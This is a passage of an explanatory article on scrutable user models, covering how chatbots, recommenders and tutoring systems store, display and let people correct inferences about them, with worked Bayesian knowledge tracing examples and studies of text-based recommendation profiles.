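# Inspectable user models: how AI systems can show people the profiles held on them, and how errors in those profiles are traced

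## What a user model is and what it means to inspect one

A user model is the information a computer system holds or infers about one person and uses to treat that person differently from others. A tutoring program has one if it estimates which fraction problems a student can solve, as does a shop that predicts what a customer will buy next. Chatbots also have user models, made up of notes saved from earlier conversations and assumptions formed while a person is typing.

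*The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems* (Kass and Finin, 1989) adapts a definition from Wahlster and Kobsa, for whom a user model "contains explicit assumptions on all aspects of the user" that may matter to how the system behaves. In the paper's simplest example, a traveller asks at a station information booth when the next airport train leaves, and the attendant assumes that the traveller wants to board it. The definition fits present systems less well, because much of what they hold about people is never written down as an explicit assumption, and those parts are the hardest to inspect.

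An example of a small mistake helps define the terms. A person tells a chatbot that a vegan friend is coming to dinner on Saturday and asks for three recipes. The following week the same person, who eats meat, asks for a quick weeknight meal, and the chatbot offers lentils and then tofu because it now treats that person as vegan.

The Saturday message is the *evidence*, something the person said or did from which the system drew a conclusion. "The user is vegan" is a *component*, one separable part of the user model. It is also an *inferred attribute*, because the host never said it. If the chatbot has a page where the host can read what it holds, that readable version is the *profile*. Real user models have many more components. In 2009, Gianforme, Miranda and colleagues were already considering models with hundreds or thousands of them in *From Classic User Modeling to Scrutable User Modeling*.

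Stored facts are easily confused with inferences. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a user, Alice, who asks a chatbot to help her write an email to her manager requesting sick leave. The system can store the fact that she asked. Her role at work, her relationship with her manager and her health are inferences, because she described none of them. A language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) can guess all three from general knowledge of workplaces. Monteiro and colleagues describe two steps, from messages to facts and from facts to attributes. In the vegan case, the error occurred in the second step, because the fact itself was correct.

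### Four forms of user model

A system could hold the belief that the host is vegan in any of four forms, and the form largely determines how much of it the host could read.

The oldest kind of user model is a set of stored records with scores. Some of the programs that Kass and Finin describe only gave each user a number for expertise. A record today might hold an attribute (diet), a value (vegan) and a confidence of 0.8. Showing such a record is technically easy. *Connectionist Recommendation in the Wild* (2018), a study of neural networks that recommend courses to students, treats the choice to show it as a matter of policy. The host could read the entry and see that its confidence score is fairly high, but could not see the reason for it unless the system also keeps the evidence for each entry, as some do.

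A user model can also be a few sentences of ordinary language, such as "The user is vegan, cooks on weeknights and has a small kitchen." *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) proposes such summaries and assumes they are short enough for a person to check properly. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) points out that a film viewer can edit a text profile by striking out a dislike the system wrongly inferred or adding a new interest in horror. ChatGPT moved in this direction in June 2026, when OpenAI launched a new version of "dreaming", a background process that draws memories from many conversations and lets the user review a summary of them.

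A person can read every word of a text profile, but the profile may leave out information the system uses. OpenAI describes the ChatGPT summary as a high-level view that does not necessarily include every detail or source the memory can draw on, so the host might find nothing about diet in the summary and ChatGPT might still suggest lentils.

Recommendation systems commonly use numeric vectors instead. Such a system represents each user as a long list of numbers, called a user embedding. One way to make it is to give every product its own list, arranged so that similar products have similar lists, and then to average the lists of everything the person has bought. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, work out what such an average contains. If a customer's behaviour mixes a few patterns out of K possible ones, the vector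 comes out approximately as

u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K

Here u is the user's vector. Each d is the average vector of the purchases typical of one pattern, such as "dog lover" or "new parent". Each w is that pattern's share of the user's behaviour, and most w's are zero.

The formula shows why people can't read the list directly. A pattern generally spreads across many of the numbers, so there may be no single number for dogs or for diet. Patterns that overlap, such as "coffee connoisseur" and "home barista", point in similar directions and are hard to tell apart. If a host bought three vegan cookbooks as presents, their vector would shift a little towards people who cook without meat. The host could look at the whole list without finding the shift, and there would be no entry to delete to undo it.

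Researchers can still recover some of the information in a vector. Kozaczuk and colleagues trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split the vectors back into patterns. They tested it on 100,000 simulated shoppers whose habits they had built from 75 known patterns, and it recovered most of the patterns. For vectors from real data, where nobody knows the true patterns, they had a language model name the ones the autoencoder found. With this method, a customer could read an estimate of what the vector contains.

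Activations are the shortest-lived form. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a language model turns the words it receives into long lists of numbers, works on those, and turns the result back into words. The numbers in the middle are the activations, which the model computes while it processes a text. They have no labels.

Researchers with access to a chatbot's activations, the numbers it computes internally, can read a little of what it represents about a user, but ordinary users can read none of it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained small classifiers, called probes, on the activations of an open chatbot model and found approximate traces of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports that probes on two other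 models predicted users' demographic groups better than simple baselines, though only in some of the later layers.

A probe of this kind can accurately recover what the model believes about a person even when that belief is wrong. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* that the goal is to recover who the model takes the user to be, which may differ from who the user is. For the host, this means the model could bring up lentils later in the same conversation even with memory switched off and the profile page empty.

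### Seeing, correcting and tracing

A person who wants to inspect a user model may want to see a component of it, correct it, or trace it. Seeing a component means being able to read what the system holds, such as "vegan". Correcting it means changing or removing it so that the change lasts. Tracing it means finding which message and which processing step produced it, using a record called the component's *provenance*. Users' own questions reflect these distinctions. *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* (2020) lists "How can I correct system errors?" separately from the question of how the system produced its model.

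Researchers call systems that offer all three *scrutable*, though the term originally covered less. According to *Connectionist Recommendation in the Wild*, Kay introduced it for tutoring systems that let learners examine the system's conclusions about them and, to a degree, how it reaches them. Later authors extended the term to include letting users change the model. Gianforme and colleagues also ask that users be able to examine the processes that *use* the data, which means following a component forward to the behaviour it causes as well as back to its origin.

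Many systems let people see their profile or correct it, but not both. For example, pressing "not interested" under a video corrects the profile without showing it. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), which describes the editable interest profiles that Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook, notes that such reactions can influence later predictions but do not reveal what lasting preference the system inferred or whether the correction persisted.

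The dashboard that Chen and colleagues built displays the chatbot's current estimate of each user attribute with a confidence percentage. The user can pin an attribute to a different value and get a new answer. If the chatbot has classified a woman as a man, she can see and correct the error, but the dashboard does not help her trace it to the sentence that led to it.

Monteiro and colleagues built a research tool, the Reflective Layer, that takes a person's exported ChatGPT history, generates inferences a language model could draw from it, and links each one to the messages behind it. One sample entry, that the user may feel work pressure while sick, has a confidence of 78% and is linked to the user's request for sick leave. Because the tool works on an exported copy, deleting an inference there would change nothing in ChatGPT, which may never have drawn that inference.

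A system can accept a correction to a profile and still behave as before. Guo and colleagues therefore call an interest profile "legible" if people can judge whether its entries fit them, and call recommendations "steerable" through it only if accepted edits persist and measurably change what the system delivers. A correction can also be partial. According to OpenAI, the "Don't mention this again" option in ChatGPT's memory summary reduces future references to a piece of information but does not delete the original source. The host might see fewer mentions of lentils while the misread message remains stored.

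Tracing also matters when a profile contains no wrong entry. A user may mention a nut allergy and still get a recipe with nuts in it, either because the system never stored the allergy or because it stored it but didn't retrieve it. *MemAudit* (2026) sets out a procedure for finding where the information was lost.

### Four kinds of error

Entries and answers go wrong in different ways, and the differences matter because each calls for a different repair.

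In a **false observation**, the evidence is not about the person being modelled. Gianforme and colleagues give the example of a user who lends someone else an account, so that the system draws conclusions about the owner from the borrower's behaviour. In their subtler example, a colleague dictates a series of complex commands to the user, and the system records the user as an expert. More careful reasoning from the same evidence would not correct either conclusion.

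In an **unsupported inference**, the observation is right and the conclusion goes beyond it. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, call this over-inference. They imagine telling a new acquaintance that you are a software engineer, that you went rock climbing at the weekend and that your cat knocked over your coffee, and then hearing that you live in a minimalist apartment, are probably single and like indie rock. They sort a system's claims about a person into four classes:

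- *grounded* claims restate what the person said;
- *reasonable* claims add a single common-sense step;
- *stereotype* claims put assumptions about a group in place of evidence about the individual;
- *fabricated* claims have no basis in the evidence at all.

Over-inference consists of stereotype and fabricated claims, which together made up 35% to 49% of each model's claims when Sun and colleagues tested twelve models. A claim in either class can still be true. Even if the engineer likes indie rock, the system had no grounds for saying so, and guessing in the same way will produce false claims about other people.

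A **fact that was once true** is harder to catch, because it was correct when the system stored it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who says they cycle to work every day and, months later, that they broke a leg playing basketball. The second message does not mention cycling, but a commuting plan based on the first would now be useless. Another user lives in Seattle and later talks about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland, without saying they have moved. The system should delete the Seattle entry but keep the cycling one, because the leg will heal and the entry will soon be true again.

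Some entries go out of date even when the user sends no new message. OpenAI's example is a note that the user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, which is no longer true by Sunday. The technology site Thurrott quotes the company as admitting that its earlier saved memories "often became stale" and could contradict one another.

The remaining kind is a **true fact applied where it does not belong**. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A woman who rents out a holiday home explains her strict no-refund policy for peak dates. Later she books a restaurant for Christmas Eve and asks whether she should enquire about its cancellation policy. The faulty answer brings up her own policy as a host, which is real and recent but irrelevant to her question as a diner. Whether a fact belongs depends on the request as much as on the fact. *How Does Personalized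 Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) treats a liking for Sichuan food as irrelevant to a question about the weather but as something that may help with a dinner order, while vegetarianism should always govern the order.

Assistants are prone to this error. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that memory systems retrieve a substantial number of stored entries even for questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed, and that the models then give those entries more attention than the question. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) warns that an agent may remember a fact correctly but use it in the wrong context. Reading the profile will not reveal this error, because every entry in it is correct.

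All four errors can look the same to the host. A guest may have borrowed the phone and typed "I'm vegan". The system may have wrongly inferred the host's own diet from the Saturday message. The host may have been vegan until last year. Or the system may have correctly stored that the host once cooked a vegan dinner for a friend, then wrongly used that note to answer a request for a Tuesday supper. Deleting "the user is vegan" fixes some of these errors but not the last, where no such entry exists. Telling them apart requires tracing the whole path from the original message to the suggested meal.

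A high average accuracy doesn't show which entries in a person's profile are wrong. Developers often rate a user model with a *summary metric*, a single number for the whole model. Guo and colleagues report that across 7,261 ratings by 393 users, people judged about 88.5% of the displayed interests accurate. That is an average of about eighteen ratings per person, about two of them unfavourable, but some profiles may contain no mistakes and others half a dozen. The metric also counts every entry equally, although the damage an entry does depends on how often the system acts on it. If a profile has eighteen entries and only "vegan" is wrong, it is 94% accurate, but a system that uses it to choose dinner could still choose the wrong meal every night.

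## Profiles that keep the evidence for each belief

The host in the lentil example could find out where "vegan" came from if the system had kept the original request alongside the entry. Judy Kay, the University of Sydney computer scientist who introduced the term *scrutable*, has spent decades building user models that keep this kind of evidence. *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* (Kay, 1994) describes an early toolkit called um and two very different uses of it. A group of coaching programs helped people learn more about their text editor, and a movie advisor built a model of a person's tastes to filter a database of films. The toolkit included viewers that let people check whether their user model was correct.

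*Personis* (Kay, Kummerfeld and Lauder, 2002) presents a later system that uses the same ideas, a server for user models. Any number of programs can add to a person's model on the server and read from it, so the model isn't split among them. The person is supposed to control what goes in and which parts each program can read.

### From evidence to a value

Personis arranges a user model as a tree. The branches are contexts, such as "food", and the leaves are components, such as "diet". A component holds a list of evidence rather than a fixed value.

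A program that has learned something about the person sends it to the model with an operation called *tell*. Personis adds the time, the name of the program and the type of evidence (for example, whether the person stated it explicitly), then appends the item to the component's list. It calculates nothing at this point. Earlier items stay in the list, even if they contradict the new one.

A program that needs information sends an *ask*. A filter selects the evidence the program may use, and a rule called a resolver turns the selected items into a single value. The program can choose among the permitted resolvers or accept the default. A resolver can be as simple as "take the latest item" or as complex as a statistical model.

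*MyPlace*, by Carmichael, Kay and Kummerfeld, applies the scheme to a building with location sensors. When a Bluetooth sensor in room G61b detects Bob's phone, the system records a time-stamped detection but infers nothing about Bob. It works out his location only when someone asks for it, using the devices he is carrying and the sensors that have detected them. Depending on the resolver, the answer might be a room number, map coordinates or just "at work".

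When the calculation is postponed, the system has to do it when an application asks for a value. In *PersonisJ*, Gerber, Pink and colleagues built a version for Android phones and timed 200 asks and 200 tells. An ask took about four times as long as a tell, even though the resolver they tested only returned the latest item. The gap is partly because a tell hands its work to a background process. Their design lets outside applications add evidence and request values, but not alter what the database already holds.

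Suppose the host's "diet" component contained this evidence:

| Date | Source | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | sign-up form | stated | eats meat and fish |
| 14 March | chatbot | observed | asked for three vegan recipes |
| 15 March | recipe site | observed | saved a lentil stew |

A resolver that uses the most recent item would infer that the host eats plant-based food. One that uses the person's most recent statement, and uses observations only when there is none, would infer that the host eats meat. Both resolvers have applied their rules correctly to the same list. The second rule gives the right answer here, but it would give the wrong answer for someone who became vegan in March and never updated a form.

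To explain fully why it holds a belief about a user, a system has to show both the evidence and the rule, called a resolver, that interprets it. Kay (2001), in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, imagines Jane, who reads a personalised electronic newspaper and wonders why it has picked a story about a Flipper film. If she can open that part of her user model, she may find that she rated several Flipper films highly and ordered others from an online service that shares its records. She can then see which sources counted and how the system interpreted them. Each item of evidence is dated, so she could also run the resolver on the evidence available at an earlier date to see what the model would have concluded then.

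The evidence list helps with three of the four kinds of error. If a guest typed "I'm vegan" on the host's phone, the host can recognise the time of the entry and reject it. If the items are accurate but the conclusion goes too far, the error is in the resolver. The list also shows how old a fact is, and a resolver can give older facts less weight. The list does not help when a program uses a true fact in the wrong place, because that happens after the program asks the model for the fact. Kay makes a related point about Jane's newspaper, where some of Jane's questions are as much about the program that chooses the stories as about the model it uses.

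The record also depends on the first program reporting what happened rather than what it concluded. Personis stores whatever that program sends, which may already be an interpretation. In the table, the chatbot has left out the friend who was coming to dinner. If it had sent "user is vegan" instead, the host would see only the chatbot's conclusion and its date.

### What students see

Researchers have tried this kind of openness most in education. A tutoring program keeps a *learner model*, a user model of what a student knows and misunderstands. An *open learner model* is one that the student can see in a form they can understand.

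The most common display is the skill meter, a row of bars that fill as the student progresses. SQL-Tutor, which teaches the database language SQL, checks students' work against hundreds of rules that would mean little to a beginner. Bull and Kay (2013) explain in *Open Learner Models as Drivers for Metacognitive Processes* that it shows only six bars, one for each main part of the language. Green marks what the student has demonstrated correctly, red incorrect understanding, and white material not yet reached.

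OLMlets, a system that teachers can use with any subject, has a more specific display that describes possible misconceptions in words. A student might read, "You may believe that denominators are added when adding fractions," which is easier to act on than a half-filled bar.

A bar also shows little about how the system reached its conclusion. Kay, in *Learner Control*, calls the skill meter a good first step but notes that it gives limited access to the model behind it. She wants learners to be able to examine the processes that produced a conclusion. She also points out that a mathematics student may open the model, find an entry for "minuend" (the number from which another is subtracted) and not know the word. Better graphics will not solve this problem. People cannot check a belief about themselves that they don't understand, so the system may have to explain its vocabulary too.

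*Negotiated learner modelling to maintain today's learner models* (Bull, 2016) describes the Next-TELL model, which lists each piece of evidence behind an estimate, its weight, and whether it came from a teacher, the student, another student or an automated test. Bull and Kay describe a course model called SIV that displays sources of varying reliability. Some students placed great trust in a source that others discounted. This raises the question of who should choose the resolver, since a student might accept every item on the list and still object to the weights it assigns.

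### The number behind the bar

Many tutors calculate a skill estimate with *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, a method that Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s. It treats a skill as something a student either knows or doesn't know. The tutor cannot observe which, so it keeps a probability, L, and revises it after each answer using four parameters:

- the **prior**, L₀, is the probability that the student knew the skill before the first question;
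- the **slip** rate, S, is the probability of a wrong answer from a student who knows the skill;
- the **guess** rate, G, is the probability of a right answer from a student who doesn't;
- the **learning** rate, T, is the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill picks it up at one practice opportunity.

Each update has two steps. The tutor first revises L in light of the answer. After a right answer the revised value is

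L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

and after a wrong answer it is

L′ = L·S / [L·S + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

The top line is the probability that the student knew the skill and gave this answer. The bottom line adds the probability of the same answer from a student who didn't know it. The tutor then allows for learning during the exercise:

new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

Suppose a pupil is subtracting fractions, with a prior of 0.40, a slip rate of 0.10, a guess rate of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.10. She gets the first question right. The chance that she knew the skill and answered correctly is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the chance that she didn't know it and guessed correctly is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. The probability that she knew the skill, given her correct answer, is therefore L′ = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. The learning step adds 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025, which raises her estimate to 0.775.

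She gets the next question wrong. The chance that she knew the skill and slipped is 0.775 × 0.10 = 0.0775, and the chance that she didn't know it and didn't guess correctly is 0.225 × 0.80 = 0.18. So L′ = 0.0775 / 0.2575, or about 0.301. After the learning step the estimate is about **0.371**, so the bar drops from about three-quarters full to little more than a third.

But the pupil knows that she worked out 5/12 and typed 5/21. The formula already allows for such a slip. The 0.301 is the tutor's probability that she knew the skill and slipped, given that her answer was wrong. Her information would settle whether she slipped, and an open learner model gives her a way to enter it.

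What she sees next depends on what the tutor does with the disputed answer:

| Treatment of the second answer | Estimate shown | Predicted chance of a right answer next |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as wrong | 0.371 | 46% |
| Struck out entirely | 0.775 | 74% |
| Struck out, but the practice still counts | 0.798 | 76% |
| Counts as right | 0.945 | 86% |

Striking out the answer entirely puts the bar back where it was. The third treatment is arguably fairer, because she did practise subtracting fractions even if the tutor could infer nothing from what she typed. In the last treatment, the tutor goes further and accepts her word that she had the right answer.

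To do any of this reliably, the tutor needs the list of answers in order, not just its latest estimate. If the typing slip happened ten questions ago, the tutor has to go back to that point and rerun the formulas on the later answers, since each result depends on the one before it. The order of the answers also affects the estimate. A wrong answer followed by a right one would have left this pupil at about 0.530 instead of 0.371.

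In Personis's terms, Bayesian knowledge tracing is a resolver, and changing its parameters changes its estimate. With a slip rate of 0.30 and everything else the same, the pupil's two answers give an estimate of about 0.553. A tutor that classes a skill as "known" above 0.5 would class this one as known at that slip rate, but not at the earlier one. It may be impossible to tell from the data which setting is right. Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, showed that different sets of parameters can predict students' answers equally well while implying different levels of knowledge.

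The parameters can also explain results that look like mistakes. If the pupil's estimate had been 0.05 before a wrong answer, it would have *risen* to about 0.106, because the learning step adds more than the wrong answer takes away. If a student asked why her bar grew after an error, the tutor could show her the learning rate. The standard method also has no parameter for forgetting, so if she masters a skill in September and loses it by March, the displayed estimate will stay high until she starts getting questions wrong.

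### Who decides when the student disagrees

Should the tutor take the pupil's word about the typing slip? Researchers have built systems that give different answers.

| Kind of model | What the student can do | Outcome if they still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Viewable | look at the estimate | the system's estimate stands |
| Editable | change the estimate directly | the student's change stands |
| Persuadable | challenge it and answer test questions | the system decides from the answers |
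| Negotiated | argue with the system, which can argue back | in Mr Collins, the model keeps both views |

An editable model would let the pupil drag the bar back up, or higher than it was before, and students do sometimes inflate their own models. With a persuadable model, she has to prove her point. In EER-Tutor, which teaches database design, a student clicks on a disputed concept and gets a test question about it. This would quickly help someone who mistyped a fraction, since one more right answer would take her from 0.371 to about 0.754. It would not fully undo the error, because the false evidence would still be in the list.

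Mr Collins, a language-learning system that Bull and Pain described in 1995, is the classic negotiated model. For each type of sentence, it keeps both the system's inference about how well the student understands it and the student's own confidence. The student sees these two sets of beliefs in a table. When they differ, either the student or the system can open a discussion, and both can challenge a belief, offer evidence, ask for an explanation, agree, disagree, or propose or accept a compromise. Students choose their moves from menus and can support them with statements such as "I have forgotten" or "I have read".

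If the discussion fails, Mr Collins stores the two beliefs separately. This approach is the closest to Kay's because it records the contradiction without forcing a resolution. But a tutor still has to choose the next exercise, and the two beliefs may call for different ones.

Bull describes two other ways to settle a dispute. In xOLM, the student's challenge succeeds. In EI-OSM, students, parents and teachers can all provide evidence, but the final decision belongs to the teacher, who may know things that neither the student nor the software can show.

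The xOLM system also distinguishes three kinds of objection that an edit button would treat as the same. A student can dispute the use of a piece of evidence ("I misunderstood the goal of the exercise"), dispute the evidence itself ("I don't think this exercise was so easy"), or accept all the evidence but reject the way the system combined it. In the first two cases, the designer can look at particular exercises. In the third, the designer needs to examine the resolver, which combines the evidence.

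### Whether seeing the model helps

The clearest comparison between a viewable and a negotiated model comes from CALMsystem, a science program for children that uses the same moves as Mr Collins. It showed children their estimated understanding of each topic as a face with a bigger or smaller smile. Kerly and Bull (2008) tested it with 25 pupils aged 10 and 11. One group could only look at the model, while the other could also discuss it with a chatbot by typing questions such as "why do we think differently?"

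Both groups became significantly better at judging their own knowledge, and according to Bull the group that could negotiate improved significantly more. Given the small numbers, this is good evidence that negotiation helped. It is weaker evidence that seeing the model helped, because both groups could see it, and some of the improvement they shared may have come from being asked to assess themselves repeatedly.

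The evidence of an effect on learning is better for SQL-Tutor's six bars. Bull and Kay report that Mitrovic and Martin's evaluation of them (2007) found significant learning benefits, especially for weaker students. The bars also helped students choose which problem to tackle next, which could explain how such a simple display affects learning. Self-assessment also improved, at least among the weaker students. Bull also lists Long and Aleven's 2013 study of a tutor with skill meters among those that found gains in learning or in the accuracy of self-assessment.

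The studies of elaborate negotiation are small and mostly concern attitudes and use. The nine participants in the Mr Collins study challenged the model when they disagreed with it, and most were happy for the system to challenge them in return. A study of STyLE-OLM, where students argue by building diagrams of concepts, had seven participants, and the evaluation of EER-Tutor had 11. Bull herself describes most of these studies as quite limited.

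A larger study, of a system called VisMod, suggests that the setting changes what students do with an open model. Zapata-Rivera and Greer (2004) had 110 children aged 10 to 12 inspect models of their knowledge of cell biology in six arrangements, including alone, in pairs, with a teacher and with an on-screen guide. Children working with a teacher went through the model concept by concept and changed it as they talked. Pairs explained their models to each other but were less interested in entering those explanations into the system, so a program that learned only from what they typed would have missed the most useful part of their conversation.

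Simple displays that students can read at a glance have better evidence of an effect on learning than negotiation does. Negotiation showed promise for self-assessment in one small classroom comparison. Neither finding is much evidence about whether the models became more accurate. However, Bull cites work in which researchers planted errors in learner models and found that letting students edit the models could make them more accurate.

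### When no parameter matches the belief

All of this relies on a component that stands for one skill. In 2015 Piech and colleagues introduced a successor that doesn't have one. *Deep Knowledge Tracing* replaces the four parameters with a recurrent neural network, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward. In its simplest form it computes

hₜ = tanh(W₁xₜ + W₂hₜ₋₁ + b)

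pₜ = σ(W₃hₜ + c)

Here xₜ encodes the latest exercise and whether the student got it right. The summary hₜ is a long list of numbers computed from xₜ and the previous summary. The output pₜ gives the probability that the student would answer correctly next, for every exercise or skill in the course. The W's, b and c are weights that the network learns from many students' records, and the functions tanh and σ keep the results within a fixed range.

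A tutor could still draw a bar for fractions from pₜ, but it would show a prediction about the pupil's next answer rather than an estimate of a separate variable for "knows how to subtract fractions". The network also has no slip rate for the pupil to question. Her knowledge of fractions, if the network represents it at all, is spread across hₜ, as a shopper's habits are spread across a user embedding.

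The results can also be hard to defend to a student. Yeung and Yeung (2018), in *Addressing Two Problems in Deep Knowledge Tracing*, found that a student's predicted performance on a skill could fall after they answered a question on it correctly. This cannot happen under Bayesian knowledge tracing as long as students who know a skill are more likely to answer correctly than those who guess.

Keeping the evidence is still of some use here, because the tutor can remove the mistyped answer from the pupil's record, run the network again and compare the two sets of predictions. This *counterfactual test* shows exactly how much that answer affected this network's predictions, but it doesn't explain why. The predictions for decimals and percentages may change as well, and no named quantity explains how much they should change.

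Explanation methods can produce a similar account without a separate run for every answer. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) used a technique that works backwards through the network from one prediction and scores each earlier answer by how much it contributed. They then tested the scores by deleting answers. When the network's original prediction had been right, removing the highest-scoring answers reduced its accuracy faster than removing answers at random, so the scores do identify answers that affect the prediction. A system could therefore show a pupil a bar with the answers that moved it most listed underneath, which would provide the evidence but not the resolver.

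Other researchers have tried to restore named quantities. In *Deep-IRT* (2019), Yeung used a network to estimate a student's ability and an exercise's difficulty, then combined the two with a simple formula from testing theory. A student can understand "this exercise is hard for you" and dispute it. But she can't see how the network gets the ability score from her answers, so she could see the tutor's estimate of her ability but would still need a counterfactual test or a responsibility score to find out which answers led to it.

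Tutors may not need to give up the readable version. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep Is Knowledge Tracing?*, extended the Bayesian method to allow for forgetting, differences in students' ability and skills discovered from the data. The extended version, in which each addition still had a name, predicted students' answers about as well as the deep network did.

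## Profiles written in ordinary language

A tutor can draw one bar per skill because teachers have already divided mathematics into skills. Nobody has made such a list for a person's taste in films, so a conventional recommender works out its own. *Matrix factorisation*, a standard method, gives each viewer a vector u and each film a vector v, and predicts the viewer's rating as

r̂ = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ

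The method starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them all until the predictions come close to the ratings people have given.

None of the resulting numbers has a meaning of its own. Suppose a viewer's vector is (1, 0) and a film's is (0.6, 0.8), which gives a prediction of 0.6. If we rotate every vector in the system by 90 degrees, the viewer's becomes (0, 1) and the film's becomes (−0.8, 0.6), but this prediction and all the others stay the same. The first number in the viewer's vector can't mean "likes comedies" if it can be either 1 or 0 without changing any prediction.

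A viewer who no longer likes horror films can therefore edit only old ratings, and may have to change many of them. Since 2019, several research groups have tried to replace the vector with sentences.

### Statements built from tags

Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan (2019), in *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation*, built a film recommender on tags, which are labels such as "violent" or "twist ending" that viewers attach to films. It puts ratings on a scale from −1 to 1. A viewer's weight for a tag is the average rating they gave to films with that tag. Pairs of tags get a weight as well:

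w(a, b) = average rating of films with both tags − w(a)

Suppose a viewer gave five science fiction films −1, −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the two they liked are about space exploration. The weight for science fiction is −0.3. The average for the pair is 0.5, so the pair's weight is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. A template turns this into a sentence saying that the viewer doesn't like science fiction unless it is about space exploration. (The real system would need more ratings than this, because it only uses a tag if the average differs significantly from zero.)

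Many tags can qualify, so the system scores each candidate statement by the size of its weight, its statistical strength and its coverage. Coverage is the share of the viewer's films that have the tag or the share that don't, whichever is smaller. A tag on nearly every film has coverage as low as a tag on hardly any, since neither separates the films well. The system then picks five statements, favouring those that cover films the earlier picks missed.

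To make recommendations, it scores each film as

score = popularity + Σ w log P(tag | film) − Σ |w| log P(tag | film)

where the first sum runs over the tags the viewer likes and the second over those they dislike. P(tag | film) is higher for a film that has the tag, so a film gains from each liked tag and loses from each disliked one. The popularity term reflects other people's ratings and is the same for every viewer.

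Balog and colleagues tried this on 122 people, who rated some films, checked their five statements and then rated recommendations. They measured the results with NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the films a person likes are near the top of the list. The five statements scored 0.643 with the popularity term, compared with 0.511 for a conventional recommender. But recommending the most popular films scored 0.628, and the statements scored only 0.499 without the popularity term. On a larger set of existing ratings, the tag model scored 0.228 and the same conventional recommender scored 0.359, although people hadn't rated most of the films recommended in that test, so those films counted as misses.

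People accepted 57% of the statements about a single tag and 34% of those about a pair of tags. Another 36% of the single-tag statements were unsupported inferences, meaning that people agreed about the example film but rejected the generalisation. Replacing the rejected statements with the next candidates changed the score from 0.643 to 0.645, too small a difference to count as an improvement.

### From fixed sentences to free text

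The tag model only let viewers remove parts of sentences. In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022), Radlinski, Balog and three colleagues proposed that the profile be free text, short and clear enough for a person to review and edit, and that the system base its recommendations only on that text. One of their imagined viewers asks for positive science fiction, "especially at the end of the week", which would be hard to express with tags.

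They also noted that the 2019 system used tag weights that its sentences left out. Two viewers could therefore have read identical profiles and received different films.

If a system bases every prediction on the text profile alone, a taste that the viewer deletes isn't kept anywhere else, but a short text can't hold everything in a long list of ratings. It can't even list every film the viewer has already seen, so according to the 2022 proposal, a system may need a separate record to avoid repeats. Adding a hidden vector alongside the text supplies the missing detail but also keeps the tastes that the viewer deleted.

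### Mixing text with a hidden vector

Penaloza, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *TEARS*, made this trade-off adjustable. (The name stands for textual representations for scrutable recommendations.) A language model writes a summary of about 170 words from up to 50 of a person's ratings. One network turns the summary into a vector z_s, and a conventional recommender turns the ratings into a vector z_r. The system mixes the two:

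z_c = αz_s + (1 − α)z_r

It then computes recommendations from z_c. At α = 1 only the text counts, and at α = 0 only the ratings do.

Under the formula, if rewriting the summary moves z_s by Δ and the ratings stay the same, z_c moves by αΔ. At α = 0.2, four-fifths of the weight is on a vector that the edit cannot change.

Adding two vectors only makes sense if the numbers in each position represent the same thing, and training two networks separately would not ensure this. TEARS therefore penalizes the distance between z_s and z_r during training. When Penaloza and colleagues removed the penalty, large edits to the text had about 45% less effect.

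They measured accuracy on two sets of film ratings and one of book ratings. The figures below are NDCG for the top 50 recommendations. Where they tested two versions, the figure is for the better one.

| What the system used | MovieLens | Netflix | Goodbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 0.274 | 0.482 | 0.179 |
| Text only, trained without the ratings vector | 0.250 | 0.439 | 0.153 |
| Text only, trained alongside the ratings vector | 0.276 | 0.455 | 0.159 |
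| Text and ratings mixed | 0.287 | 0.485 | 0.183 |
| Share of each genre in the person's history | 0.248 | 0.440 | 0.161 |

Training on the text summaries alone lowered the score by 9% to 15%. The summaries did about as well as a list of genre percentages, so either they contained little extra information or the network failed to use it.

The third row is more encouraging. The recommendations still pass entirely through the text, but the network learned to interpret it with the ratings vector as a guide. The loss in performance falls to about 6% on Netflix and 11% on Goodbooks, and disappears on MovieLens. A designer could use the hidden ratings vector during training and then switch it off, so that recommendations depend only on the profile people can read.

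Training the language model that writes the profile can also improve accuracy. In *End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write profiles that lead to good recommendations, and matched the accuracy of leading vector-based methods. Such training could favour phrases that help the recommender but mean little to a person, so they also used crowdworkers and simulations with GPT-4 to check whether the profiles were still interpretable.

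### Whether an edit changes the recommendations

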